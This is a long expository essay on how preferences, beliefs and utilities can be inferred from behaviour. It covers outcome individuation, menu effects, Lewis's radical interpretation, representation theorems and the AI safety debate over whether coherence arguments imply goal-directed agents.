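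Broome saw that if interpreters may divide outcomes whenever they like, they can make any behaviour satisfy transitivity. He avoids this by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that can justify a preference between them. Cowardice and the time of day at which the traveller arrives in Berkeley are plausibly such differences. The rule excludes the 0–1 function for most behaviour, because that function can rank a history in which someone scratches her ear at 9:01 above an otherwise identical history in which she does it at 9:02. Nothing justifies preferring one to the other, so under Broome's rule they are the same outcome.

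The difficulty is that the interpreter now needs to know what could justify a preference. Suppose our drinker chooses coffee over tea on some days and tea over coffee on others, and the only known difference is the date. A date alone can't justify a preference, so she counts as inconsistent. Then the interpreter learns that her religious fast forbids coffee on certain days. Her choices now seem reasonable, provided the interpreter accepts that a fast can give someone a reason. An interpreter who thought fasting was silly could apply the same rule and classify her convictions as a mistake. Under this rule, the interpreter's own values affect how the outcomes are described, before they have inferred anything about what the agent values.

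Broome would agree that values enter at this point, and he uses this to argue against the Humean view that reason requires our preferences to be consistent but cannot criticise what we ultimately want. If consistency has content only under a rule about which preferences are justified, a Humean cannot require consistency without also accepting such a rule.

Mamou disagrees in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), arguing that decision theory presupposes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, and offers no test of whether that description is legitimate. On this account, whether cowardice belongs in Maurice's outcomes depends on whether he cares about it, and nobody has to judge whether he is right to care. The theory's axioms apply only after the outcomes have been described.

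This is a good answer for Maurice when he is deciding what to do, because he can consult his own concerns. It is much less helpful to an observer, who doesn't know what those concerns are. If the observer may add whatever would make Maurice consistent, just because he might care about it, the requirement again rules nothing out. The observer needs some independent evidence of what matters to Maurice.

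Filipović (2024), in *Normative decision theory and reindividuation of the outcomes*, reviews the main attempts to solve the problem and concludes that each one leaves the requirements of rationality either too permissive or unjustified. Filipović would rather give up the finer descriptions and accept that requirements such as transitivity do not hold universally. An interpreter could then expect transitive choices among groceries but not where courage or good manners are at stake. This would avoid some contrived redescriptions, but someone would still have to decide which domain each choice belongs to, and the behaviour may not show it.

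A less demanding alternative appeals to what is normal instead of what is reasonable. Wedgwood describes an "interpretivist" view on which having a preference just means that the best interpretation of one's behaviour ascribes it. The best interpretation has to fit the observed choices, satisfy the axioms as far as possible, and ascribe preferences that are broadly normal for agents in those circumstances. Most people care whether it is dinner time and hardly anyone cares whether the date is a prime number, so an interpreter can allow for the first concern and ignore the second without judging whether either is reasonable. An interpreter can easily accommodate the fast if they know that many of the drinker's neighbours keep it. This approach works badly for eccentrics, and for agents so unfamiliar that nobody knows what is normal for them. Wedgwood himself rejects it, on mentalist grounds,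 as a basis for a theory of rational choice.

### What a menu can reveal

Broome's problem arises even if the interpreter describes each item correctly, because the other items on offer can matter too. Suppose a waiter offers our drinker tea or coffee. Her utilities are the same as at home, and she thinks the café is as likely to serve bad coffee as good, so she orders tea. The waiter then mentions that they also have espresso. She doesn't like espresso, but a café with an espresso machine probably makes decent coffee. She now thinks the coffee is good with probability 0.9, which raises its expected utility from 5 to 9. The expected utility of tea is still 6, so she switches to coffee.

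A customer chose tea when coffee was available, then chose coffee from a longer menu that still included tea. Her choices violate the version of the weak axiom that applies to menus, although her tastes never changed and she sensibly updated her beliefs about the coffee after seeing the longer menu.

A menu can affect a choice without conveying any information. A guest sees one biscuit on the plate and leaves it because taking the last one would be rude, but she would have taken one if there had been two. Again, her choices violate the axiom even though there is nothing wrong with them.

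Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that the idea of internal consistency is confused, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He answers yes to the question in the title of *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012). The guest's choices are consistent for someone who never takes the last biscuit, but the same choices are inconsistent for someone who cares only about getting biscuits.

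Including the entire menu in the description of each outcome would rescue internal consistency only by making it empty, for the same reason as in Cyril's case. "A biscuit from a plate of one" would differ from "a biscuit from a plate of two". Each outcome would then appear on only one menu, so no choice from one menu could conflict with a choice from another.

A more selective description works better. Suppose the interpreter distinguishes only between taking the last biscuit and taking one that leaves others on the plate. The polite guest is then consistent, but a guest is inconsistent if she takes nothing when offered only the last biscuit, yet takes the biscuit when she could also have had an apple. The consistency condition rules out this second pattern because the description includes one feature of the menu and ignores the rest. The interpreter knew to include that feature only because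 he knew something about table manners.

Sen's argument therefore seems right about purely internal conditions, but consistency conditions can still be useful. An economist who tests shoppers' purchases for consistency can assume that shoppers do not treat a high price as a sign of better coffee, and that nobody considers it rude to buy the last packet. These assumptions, like the assumption that tastes stay the same, come from outside the choices, as Sen says they must.

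### The dispute over preferences for histories

The same problem is at the centre of a dispute among AI safety researchers about what consistency implies for an agent that acts over time. Yudkowsky's essay gives several arguments that an agent which avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it had consistent utilities. He suggests that if a powerful AI system never visibly wasted its resources, we could expect it to look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Some people took this to imply that any sufficiently intelligent system would pursue goals in the world.

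Rohin Shah used the 0–1 utility function to argue that the conclusion does not follow. A robot that twitches at random maximises the expectation of some utility function over histories. Nobody can exploit it, even though we would not describe it as pursuing a goal. Shah argued that consistency alone therefore does not imply that advanced AI will have goals, and that the argument needs a further premise about what the AI's preferences are like. He did not claim that people would build such a robot or that advanced AI would lack goals.

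Richard Ngo examined whether any definition of consistency could do better. He noted that the standard axioms concern preferences between hypothetical gambles at a single moment. To apply them to behaviour over time, one must specify whether the agent's preferences are about *states* (snapshots of the world at an instant) or *trajectories* (whole sequences of states and actions). The traveller who pays to go round in a circle has inconsistent preferences if they are about states, but if they are about trajectories, she may like round trips. Every observed sequence of actions is consistent with some preference about trajectories, so Ngo concluded that under this option the consistency condition rules out no behaviour.

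Restricting preferences to states excludes some sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world may not show whether that has happened, because records can be lost or forged. Shah gives the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest.

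Ngo also pointed out that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since she is slightly older and remembers the journey. If states include such details, each choice reveals a preference between a new pair of states, so the revealed preferences can never conflict. People ignore most of these details, but the axioms don't require an agent to ignore them.

Uncertainty makes matters worse, because an observer who can ascribe any starting beliefs to the agent can find some that justify any finite series of actions. For example, the traveller might think that each taxi ride prevents an earthquake. An interpreter could demand "reasonable" starting beliefs, but Ngo noted that there is no agreement on what that means. He concluded that a consistency condition with real content would have to rely on the categories people find important and on vague standards of reasonableness, and that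 these, rather than the mathematics, would then constrain the interpretation.

### Wentworth's toy theorem

John Wentworth thought this criticism missed the purpose of consistency conditions. In his view, the useful question is whether an agent maximises utility over some specified kind of thing. He considered an agent that cares only about the state of the world at a fixed final time, in a deterministic environment where each action has a known result. He proved a simple theorem that some policies are then optimal only if the utility function gives every final state the same value.

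The three cities can illustrate the theorem. Suppose the day has three legs, and on each leg the traveller can stay where she is or take a taxi from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, or from Berkeley to San Francisco. She cares only about where she sleeps. Let s, j and b be the values of sleeping in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and ignore the fares for now.

Suppose her policy is to take the taxi on every leg, whichever city she is in. On the last leg, she would go from San Francisco to San Jose when she could have stayed, which is optimal only if j ≥ s. From San Jose she would go to Berkeley, so b ≥ j, and from Berkeley she would go to San Francisco, so s ≥ b. Then s ≥ b ≥ j ≥ s, so all three values must be equal, and no preference about where to sleep can explain her policy.

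If she stays in Berkeley whenever she gets there, but still takes the taxi from the other two cities, the conditions on the last leg are j ≥ s, b ≥ j and b ≥ s. Values of 0 for San Francisco, 1 for San Jose and 2 for Berkeley satisfy all three, and her choices on the earlier legs are also optimal for these values. She could want to spend the night in Berkeley.

The implications of a cycle depend partly on how the agent breaks ties. Wentworth's earlier post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, works through a similar cycle with a cookie, a carrot and a pizza. If an agent always chooses at random between equally good options, a definite choice reveals a strict preference, and the cycle is a contradiction. If it can break ties in any way, the cycle shows only that the three items have the same value. Other outcomes could still have different values, so a single small cycle doesn't necessarily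 make the agent's preferences trivial.

Choices made long before the final outcome can also show that two outcomes are equally valuable. Suppose that by noon the traveller can reach either a bus stop or a station, whether she starts from home or from her office. From the bus stop she will end up in Berkeley, and from the station in San Jose. If she goes to the bus stop from home but to the station from the office, the two places must be equally valuable to her. Since she values them only for where they lead, sleeping in Berkeley must be exactly as good for her as sleeping in San Jose.

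The proof of the theorem links equalities of this kind. If they connect every possible final state, only a constant utility function makes the policy optimal. Otherwise, the final states fall into groups of equal value that one can rank without a cycle. Numbering the groups in order then gives a non-constant utility function that makes the policy optimal.

Unlike a money pump, this argument works without a trader who exploits the traveller. It also extends to agents that are only roughly optimal. If each of the traveller's choices on the last leg may be up to ε worse than the best available, the cycle implies that s, j and b differ by at most 2ε.

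The theorem regains content by grouping outcomes coarsely. It treats all nights in Berkeley as the same, however the traveller got there and whatever happened on the way. A different description of the final state can change the results completely. Consider a traveller who always stays in whichever city she starts in. On the last leg her policy requires s ≥ j, j ≥ b and b ≥ s, so she fails the test as badly as the traveller who keeps moving. But if the final state includes the money in her purse, she has an obvious reason to stay, which is to save the fare. The traveller who keeps moving can also pass this revised test if we allow that she might prefer to have less money. To exclude that, the interpreter has to assume that more money is better, much as economists assume that shoppers always want more of something.

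The theorem also cannot be used to show that a single trip was inconsistent. The traveller who went from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back again ended the day in San Francisco. If s is 1 and the other values are 0, that was an optimal place to end up, though she could have stayed at home. In a deterministic environment, the interpreter can make any single history optimal in this way, by giving a value of 1 to the state in which it ended and 0 to the rest. The contradiction in the traveller's policy depended on what she would have done on the last leg from the two cities she was not in. An observer has to infer that from other days, and so has to decide which days count as the same situation.

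If the final state included her memories or a full diary, the test would again rule out no behaviour. Different routes would never lead to the same final state, so her choices at different starting points would never concern the same pair of outcomes. This is Ngo's objection about sunburn and memory, and Wentworth avoids it only by assuming that the states do not record the path.

Valuing what happens along the way also undermines the result. If the traveller gets 10 points of enjoyment from every taxi ride and doesn't care where she sleeps, taking every taxi is the best policy. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* acknowledges that suitable short-term utilities can account for any pattern of valuing one state over another. According to Wentworth, consistency becomes informative when an agent acts now mainly for the sake of something much later. That describes someone saving for retirement better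 than someone who enjoys taxis, and an observer may not know in advance which kind of agent they are watching.

The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows what state it is in. Without that assumption the proof fails, because the agent's best action may depend on what it has learned and what it still needs to find out. For example, the traveller might go to Berkeley just to see whether her friends are home. Wentworth called the result a toy for this reason. In the more realistic problem, the interpreter has to infer the agent's beliefs and values together.

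Shah and Wentworth disagreed less than it first appeared. Shah accepted that consistency rules out some behaviour once an observer knows what an agent would do in other circumstances and has restricted what its preferences can be about. For a particular system, the restriction is often obvious. Wentworth's example was a bacterium swimming in search of food, which has to use limited resources efficiently. Shah objected to arguments that assume only that a system is intelligent, because intelligence alone does not determine which outcomes the system treats as the same.

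Another participant in the debate suggested counting two histories as the same outcome if no process likely to have selected or trained the agent would distinguish between them. Evolution presumably never favoured one random sequence of twitches over another, so the rule would exclude a utility function that rewards one exact sequence. The rule is attractive because it depends on facts about the agent's origins instead of the interpreter's view of what is reasonable. However, it requires knowing which differences affected the agent's selection or training, and an agent could still come to care about differences that had no effect. The musician who insists on playing every note of the song may well be an example.

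## Linking a history to its continuations and to other agents

The traveller in Wentworth's theorem always knows which city she is in, so the interpreter only has to work out what she values. Most agents are unsure of something that matters to them, so their choices depend on both their beliefs and their values. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to infer both at once. He imagined an ordinary man called Karl and asked how his beliefs and desires follow from the physical facts about him, including what reaches his senses, how he moves and what he would do in other circumstances. Philosophers call this problem *radical interpretation*. Lewis spread his answer over a dozen or so articles, and *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) pieces it together and defends it.

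### Before and after a forecast

Suppose a commuter is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. With one, her utility is 5 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry. Without one, it is 0 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry. She thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, and going without has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, so she picks it up. Then she hears a forecast that lowers her probability of rain to 0.2. Carrying it now has an expected utility of 3.4 and going without has 4.8, so she puts it back.

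An interpreter who looked at the two moments separately could explain the switch differently. Perhaps the commuter ignored the forecast and still thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, but now minds getting wet less. If an umbrella in the rain is now worth 1.25 to her instead of 5, taking it has an expected utility of 2.125 and going without still has 3, so this explanation fits her second choice.

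Lewis's *principle of fit* rules it out. He represents an agent's beliefs by a probability function P and her basic values by a utility function U. In Elliott's reconstruction, an interpreter may assign P and U to an agent's state only if two conditions hold for any evidence e she might receive. First, the state that e puts her in must cause the behaviour with the highest expected utility, given U and P conditionalised on e. Second, the interpreter must assign those updated probabilities and the same U to that later state. Evidence can therefore change what the commuter expects, but not how much she minds getting wet.

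The principle also lets the interpreter combine evidence from the two choices. The umbrella improves her utility by 5 in the rain and reduces it by 3 in the dry. An interpreter who knows her probabilities but not these numbers can infer from her choice at 0.5 that the benefit is at least as large as the cost, and from her choice at 0.2 that it is at most four times the cost. If she would also take the umbrella at a probability of 0.4, the benefit must be at least one and a half times the cost. If her tastes could change between choices, these limits would apply to different tastes and the interpreter couldn't combine them.

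Fit also applies to evidence the agent never receives. Suppose the forecast had been for storms. The commuter's state after that forecast would have come from the same earlier state as her actual one, so the interpreter must trace both back to the same P and U. What she would have done in the storm case therefore constrains how to interpret her now. Elliott gives the example of someone who fears clowns but lives in a town that the circus never visits. His disposition to run from clowns is part of having that fear, even though he never runs.

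Elliott uses this to criticise a common picture of Lewis's theory. Anandi Hattiangadi had compared the theory to a vote between Ms Charity, who ranks interpretations by how well Karl's beliefs match the evidence he has received, and Ms Rationalisation, who ranks them by how well they justify what he does. Neither ranking depends on what Karl would have done after evidence he never received, so no compromise between them can either. Lewis instead treats evidence and behaviour as inseparable parts of one causal role.

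Lewis called this version of the principle oversimplified, partly because it leaves out intentions and doesn't allow people's basic values to change. He also didn't think real people update and choose perfectly. On his view, in everyday psychology people assume one another to have a modicum of rationality but also expect mistakes, so the best interpretation isn't the one that makes Karl as rational as possible.

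### A rival that survives every forecast

The principle of fit still leaves more than one interpretation. Suppose the commuter initially gave rain a probability of 0.8, and her utilities in the rain are a quarter of those given above, so 1.25 with an umbrella and 0 without, while her utilities in the dry are unchanged. The forecast reduced the odds of rain to a quarter of what they were, from 1:1 to 1:4 (a probability of 0.2) on the original interpretation and from 4:1 to 1:1 (a probability of 0.5) on the rival one.

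| Reading | Probability of rain | Expected utility with umbrella | Expected utility without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the forecast | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Original, after the forecast | 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Rival, before the forecast | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Rival, after the forecast | 0.5 | 2.125 | 3 |

On both readings, she should take the umbrella before the forecast but not after it. Whether she takes it depends on the odds of rain multiplied by the ratio of the umbrella's benefit in the rain to its inconvenience in the dry. The rival reading makes the odds four times as large and the ratio a quarter as large, so the product stays the same. If the two readings agree about how reliable forecasts are, any forecast changes the odds by the same factor in both, so no forecast would distinguish the readings. An interpreter can build a similar rival from any other starting probability except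 0 and 1.

Offering her a bet may not help either. Suppose she can choose between a biscuit if it rains and a biscuit if it stays dry. If biscuits are equally good in any weather, the original reading implies that she is indifferent before the forecast, while the rival reading implies that she prefers to bet on rain. But the rival implies indifference too if it is combined with the assumption that a biscuit in the rain is worth a quarter of a biscuit in the dry. To use the bet to tell the readings apart, the interpreter has to assume that the weather doesn't affect a biscuit's worth.

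The principle of fit has to link the readings of the two states as well as the behaviour they cause. Elliott points out that if fit only concerned behaviour, an interpreter would have no reason to reject a mixture that uses the original reading before the forecast and the rival reading after it. Under this mixture, the probability of rain would be 0.5 both times, and the commuter would have stopped minding so much about getting wet. This is the change of taste described earlier, and no later choice could refute it. The full principle excludes the mixture but allows either reading if the interpreter uses it throughout.

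Lewis also argued that fit leaves the interpretation open, and *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) works through an example. Suppose three possible worlds contain exactly the same evidence and behaviour for the agent, and differ only in things he never finds out, such as what happens after his death. One interpretation assigns him probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for these worlds and utilities of 3, 6 and 9. Their average utility, weighted by probability, is (0.3 + 1.2 + 2.7) / 0.6 = 7. A second interpretation assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and utilities of 7, 7 and 5. The total probability is again 0.6 and the average utility is again 7, so every option has the same expected utility under both interpretations, whatever evidence arrives. Yet the third world is the likeliest and best of the three under the first interpretation, while under the second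 it is the worst and he is certain it isn't actual.

Allowing basic values to change would probably make matters worse. If they can change at random, the interpreter has fewer constraints and more rival interpretations to choose from. Elliott notes that change could help if it were regular and depended on beliefs. For example, if people who expect a lot of rain gradually grow fond of it, the two readings of the commuter would eventually predict different choices. But he doubts that people's values change regularly enough for this to solve the problem.

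### The principles of humanity

Lewis's remedy was to add *principles of humanity*, which favour interpretations that give the agent attitudes reasonable for someone who had lived her life. They mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott compares them to choosing a unit and a zero point for temperature. Many scales represent the relations between temperatures correctly, and we select one by setting a few fixed points.

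Lewis described three presumptions of this kind. Some basic desires are hard to believe anyone has, such as a craving for a saucer of mud for its own sake. Only some hypotheses could seem plausible to a person before she has seen any evidence. And the contents of beliefs and desires should not be too contrived. For example, nobody should count as having a basic desire to live a long time if she was not born on a Monday, and to live an even number of weeks if she was.

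In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis stated a similar idea as a relation between Karl and everyone else. A common method of learning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. A common system of basic values should do the same for desires. This is a coherence constraint on different people's histories. It allows Karl to disagree with us if he has seen different things, but not if the interpreter has simply given him a strange starting point.

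In the commuter's case, the interpreter can look at her past. If she has lived for years in a town where it rains on half of all days, a starting probability of 0.5 is reasonable and 0.8 is not, so the interpreter should prefer the original reading. If it rains there on four days out of five, the interpreter should prefer the rival. If it rains on two days out of three, neither starting probability is right, and a third reading seems the most reasonable. It has a starting probability of about 0.67 and rain utilities half the original ones, and it fits her choices just as well.

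That helps, but it depends on knowing what a reasonable person would think. Lewis only sketched these principles, and Elliott notes that he offered little argument that they would narrow the interpretations enough. They also seem to work best for agents like us. Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed that Martians could have different basic desires, and an interpreter who didn't know what was normal on Mars would have much less information to work with.

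### Reading one person through others

A population of similar agents also matters to Lewis because he was a *functionalist*. He thought a state's causal role, including what brings it about and what it leads to, makes it a belief or desire. The relevant role is the one a physical state typically plays across a whole population. According to Elliott, to interpret Karl we first have to interpret Karl's kind, then find out which of the kind's states Karl is in.

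Suppose that in nearly everyone, a certain brain state follows a forecast of dry weather and leads people to leave their umbrellas at home. That state is a good candidate for the belief that it will stay dry. Karl is in the same state after hearing the same forecast, but because of a quirk in his brain, it makes him reach for his umbrella. If we interpreted Karl on his own, we would probably say that he expects rain. On Lewis's view, he expects dry weather, but this belief has an unusual effect in him.

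Lewis used this idea in his first publication to explain how someone who is completely paralysed can be in pain. The person's state doesn't make them wince or cry out, but the same state typically does in other people. Lewis also said that Karl might believe he is a fool and want to be famous, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would include neither attitude. He later said that in *Radical Interpretation*, which began as a conversation with the philosopher Donald Davidson, he had ignored this possibility and conceded too much common ground.

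This is a mentalist view, and it needs more than a record of behaviour. Someone who watches Karl pick up his umbrella can't tell whether he is in the usual state for expecting rain, or in the usual state for expecting dry weather, which has an unusual effect in him. To distinguish them, the observer has to know which inner states count as the same in different people. The observer also has to choose the population. If several hundred people shared Karl's quirk, it might be better to treat them as a separate kind, in which case his state could have a different content. Lewis proposed some constraints on this choice.

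### What representation theorems can contribute

Decision theorists have proved results that appear to derive unique beliefs and values from choices alone, which might make all this seem unnecessary. A *representation theorem* lists axioms for preferences and shows that anyone who satisfies them can be represented as maximising expected utility. Afriat's theorem showed only that a suitable utility function exists. The best-known theorems about uncertainty, by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, also show that the probability function is unique, and that the utility function is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

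A theorem can help a radical interpreter only if it singles out one interpretation, applies to ordinary people and uses only information the interpreter could get from physical facts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that every existing theorem fails at least one of these tests. They call this a trilemma of underdetermination, inapplicability and inaccessibility.

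In Richard Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences don't uniquely determine her probabilities and utilities. The theory ranks propositions as pieces of news, and the value of a piece of news is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone gives sunshine, cloud and rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and utilities of 2, 0 and −2. News that it won't rain has a value of (0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 0) / 0.7, or about 0.86. If her probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15, and her utilities 4, 0 and −12, that news has a value of about 2.1, which is still worse than news of sunshine and better than news of cloud. The ranking of every other piece of news that combines these possibilities is also unchanged, so the two interpretations imply exactly the same preferences, even though they differ on whether she thinks sunshine or cloud is more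 likely.

The theorem for Jeffrey's theory requires infinitely many propositions, but the same problem arises. Preferences determine only the product of probability and utility, not how much each contributes. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that for most pairs of propositions, the interpreter couldn't tell which one Karl believes more strongly. Assuming that his utilities have no upper limit would solve this, but they doubt that this is true of people.

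Savage avoids the problem by requiring more of the agent, who must have preferences between all possible ways of assigning consequences to states of the world. These include *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. An interpreter could use such acts to compare what the commuter values in the rain with what she values in the dry, but one of them might have to give her a walk in the sunshine even when it rains. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reduced the requirement to two constant acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that if Karl thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, even this version requires an act with the same consequence whether humanity is wiped out or survives for another 200,000 years. They conclude that Savage's theory cannot be applied to ordinary people. The theory also has a problem of inaccessibility, because the theorist decides how to divide the world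 into states, acts and consequences, and Karl may divide it differently.

Other theorists add information instead. James Joyce supplements Jeffrey's preferences with a separate ranking of which propositions the agent believes more strongly. This gives a unique probability function, but the ranking is part of what the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements, such as preferring "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" to "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer someone a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice would reveal her preference between the conditionals themselves.

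Hattiangadi and Stefánsson deliberately set a high standard because they are testing an argument that physical facts fix all the facts about belief and desire. A single false interpretation that passes every test is enough to defeat that argument. Someone who only wants to forecast umbrella sales can ignore the difference between the two readings of the commuter, since both imply the same sales. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also accept that they have not ruled out every possible future theorem.

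Elliott agrees that the theorems don't determine what Karl believes, but thinks Lewis never needed them to. The theorems' axioms are usually sufficient for a unique interpretation, but someone can maximise expected utility without satisfying all of them. Nothing in everyday psychology suggests that Karl satisfies them all.

Elliott's main objection is that the theorems start from preferences, while the interpreter starts from behaviour. The usual way to get from one to the other is to assume that Karl prefers A to B if he would choose A when only A and B were available. Suppose Karl is cycling towards someone who is riding on the wrong side of the path. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather continue and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. If he couldn't change lanes, he would have to learn this before it could affect his behaviour, and he might then conclude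 that the other cyclist couldn't change lanes either. In that case he would stop, even though he actually prefers continuing to stopping, because losing an option gave him new information. The espresso on the café menu caused the same problem.

Lewis's principle of fit concerns what Karl would do if he received different evidence, rather than if he had different options. This avoids the mistake but reveals less about his preferences. If Karl ranks four options, his behaviour shows at most which one he puts first. To learn which he ranks second, we would need to know what he would do if he received evidence that ruled out his favourite and told him nothing else relevant. Real evidence consists of particular sights and sounds, which usually tell him other things too. Elliott concludes that the underdetermination is worse than Lewis thought, because it also affects preferences about the agent's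 own behaviour and evidence.

The two sides therefore agree about much of the mathematics but disagree about what an interpreter can do without the theorems. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter can't judge whether Karl's beliefs are reasonable without already knowing what his evidence means to him and what he believed before he received it. Elliott answers that the interpreter should work out experiences, beliefs, desires and options together, letting each constrain the others. This is no more circular than solving several equations at once. But equations can have many solutions, and if many interpretations fit, the interpreter can choose between them only by using the principles of humanity. Elliott's defence therefore relies mostly on these principles, which are the least developed part of Lewis's theory.

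### Interpretation maps

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) also gives a precise mathematical form, for machines, to the requirement that an interpretation change correctly with new evidence. It uses an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each internal state of a machine a probability distribution over something outside the machine. A map is consistent if interpreting the machine's new state after an input always gives the same distribution as interpreting its old state and then updating on that input by Bayes' rule. Mathematicians then say that interpreting and updating *commute*.

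In one example, they interpret a machine as inferring the bias of a coin from a series of flips, with every bias possible. Another example allows only two specific biases. For illustration, suppose the coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the machine stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Let the map assign odds of 2ᵈ to 1 that the coin favours heads when the stored number is d. If d is 2, the odds are 4 to 1. After another head, Bayes' rule raises them to 8 to 1. The machine now stores 3, to which the map also assigns odds of 8 to 1, so the interpretation is consistent.

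The condition excludes some interpretations. Suppose the machine can't store a number above 3, so another head leaves it at 3. Its interpretation would have to stay the same after that head, while Bayes' rule would double the odds. This is possible only if the machine is interpreted as already certain which coin it has. It must then still be certain after a tail takes it to 2, and after each tail that follows. So the machine can be interpreted as reasoning about these two coins only if it is certain at every point.

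Many interpretations remain, however. The unlimited machine could just as consistently be reasoning about coins that land heads 80 or 20 per cent of the time, with odds of 4ᵈ to 1. It could also have started with odds of 3 to 1 that the coin was biased towards heads, which would make its later odds 3 × 2ᵈ to 1. Its starting odds are as free as the commuter's starting probability of rain, and it makes no choices that might constrain them.

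An interpretation map resembles the part of Lewis's principle that links the readings of earlier and later states, but the map covers only beliefs and leaves out action and value. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* suggests that if the interpretation also accounts for the machine's influence on the world, the machine might properly be called an "agent" instead of a "reasoner". Later work extended the approach to machines that act to earn rewards in an environment they can only partly observe.

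### Interpreting behaviour from the outside

Interpretation maps require access to a machine's internal states. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, drop this requirement and consider only a system's inputs and outputs. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of taking an "intentional stance" towards a system, which means treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. McGregor and colleagues describe a system's behaviour by the probabilities of its next output, together with a rule for how its future behaviour depends on that output and the next input. After any history, the system's behaviour from then on is another object of the same kind.

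Interpreting the system means pairing it with an imagined environment and a goal. At each step a "success" may occur, with a probability that depends on the history so far. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. The system may never detect whether a success has occurred.

McGregor and colleagues also examine how the interpretation of a history relates to that of its continuation. In standard planning problems, *Bellman's principle* states that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the situation the agent has reached. They prove similarly that if a policy is optimal for some environment and goal, then after one step the remaining policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment and goal. The update mostly follows Bayes' rule, except that it conditions on success not having occurred yet, even if it has.

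An example shows why this condition is reasonable, though it sounds odd. Suppose a woman wants to get a letter to a friend, who is staying in Berkeley with probability 0.6 or in San Jose with probability 0.4. She can leave one copy on each of two evenings, and never hears whether either arrived. Her best plan is to leave a copy in Berkeley on the first evening and one in San Jose on the second. She should still go to San Jose on the second evening, even though she has learned nothing new about her friend and the 0.6 probability of Berkeley seems to favour going there again. If the friend is in Berkeley, the first copy has already arrived, so her second choice matters only if the friend is in San Jose.

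An interpreter who used this update would say that on the second evening she acts as if she were certain her friend was in San Jose, which is a poor description of what she believes. McGregor and colleagues call the update "value-laden" because the probabilities depend on her goal as well as her evidence. They also show that any policy that is optimal for some pair of environment and goal is optimal for at least one pair in which ordinary updating on inputs and outputs is enough. For example, we could suppose that she just likes to be in Berkeley on the first evening and in San Jose on the second, and that each visit has an even chance of satisfying her. Her beliefs would then update normally, but the interpretation would leave out her friend.

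McGregor and colleagues show that a policy is the only optimal one for some environment and goal exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. If an optimal policy chooses randomly between two actions, both must lead to equally good results. Always taking one of them would then be optimal too, so the random policy is not the only optimal one. Conversely, for any deterministic policy, consider a goal that gives an even chance of success at every step while the system follows the policy, and no chance after it departs. A system that never departs is certain to succeed eventually, while any other policy might fail. This goal closely resembles the 0–1 utility function over histories and is just as uninformative.

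Consistency over time doesn't separate agents from other systems. A thermostat and a chess program can both follow deterministic policies, and each policy is uniquely optimal for many different goals. Other researchers have proposed algorithms for telling agents from non-agents by their behaviour, assuming that the two classes are already well defined. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can, in principle, tell them apart by whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some task.

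The results change when an agent can't follow every possible policy. McGregor and colleagues show that their version of Bellman's principle still holds if, whenever two available policies could produce the same history, the agent can also follow one up to that point and the other from then on. Agents with limited memory may not be able to switch in this way. In a well-known puzzle from game theory, an absent-minded driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose he succeeds only if he takes the second. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first, and if he never turns off, he misses both. The only optimal policy for a driver with no memory is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a one-in-four chance of success. An observer who assumed that the driver could remember the first exit would have to interpret the coin tosses as indifference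 or a mistake.

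## Measuring similarity between states and courses of action

Unlike the absent-minded driver, who treats the two exits alike because he cannot tell them apart, an interpreter can usually distinguish an agent's situations but must still decide which to treat alike. Models of reward do this with a definition of similarity. The strictest definition links only histories that arrive at the same state. Looser definitions link different states, or whole courses of action, that resemble each other.

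### Histories that reach the same state

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that once an agent has reached a state, it no longer matters how she got there. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out what her preferences must be like for this to hold. It considers preferences between gambles whose prizes are histories, and starts with the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. One is transitivity, and the others are:

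- *Completeness*: she can compare any two gambles, though she may be indifferent between them.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which she prefers.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

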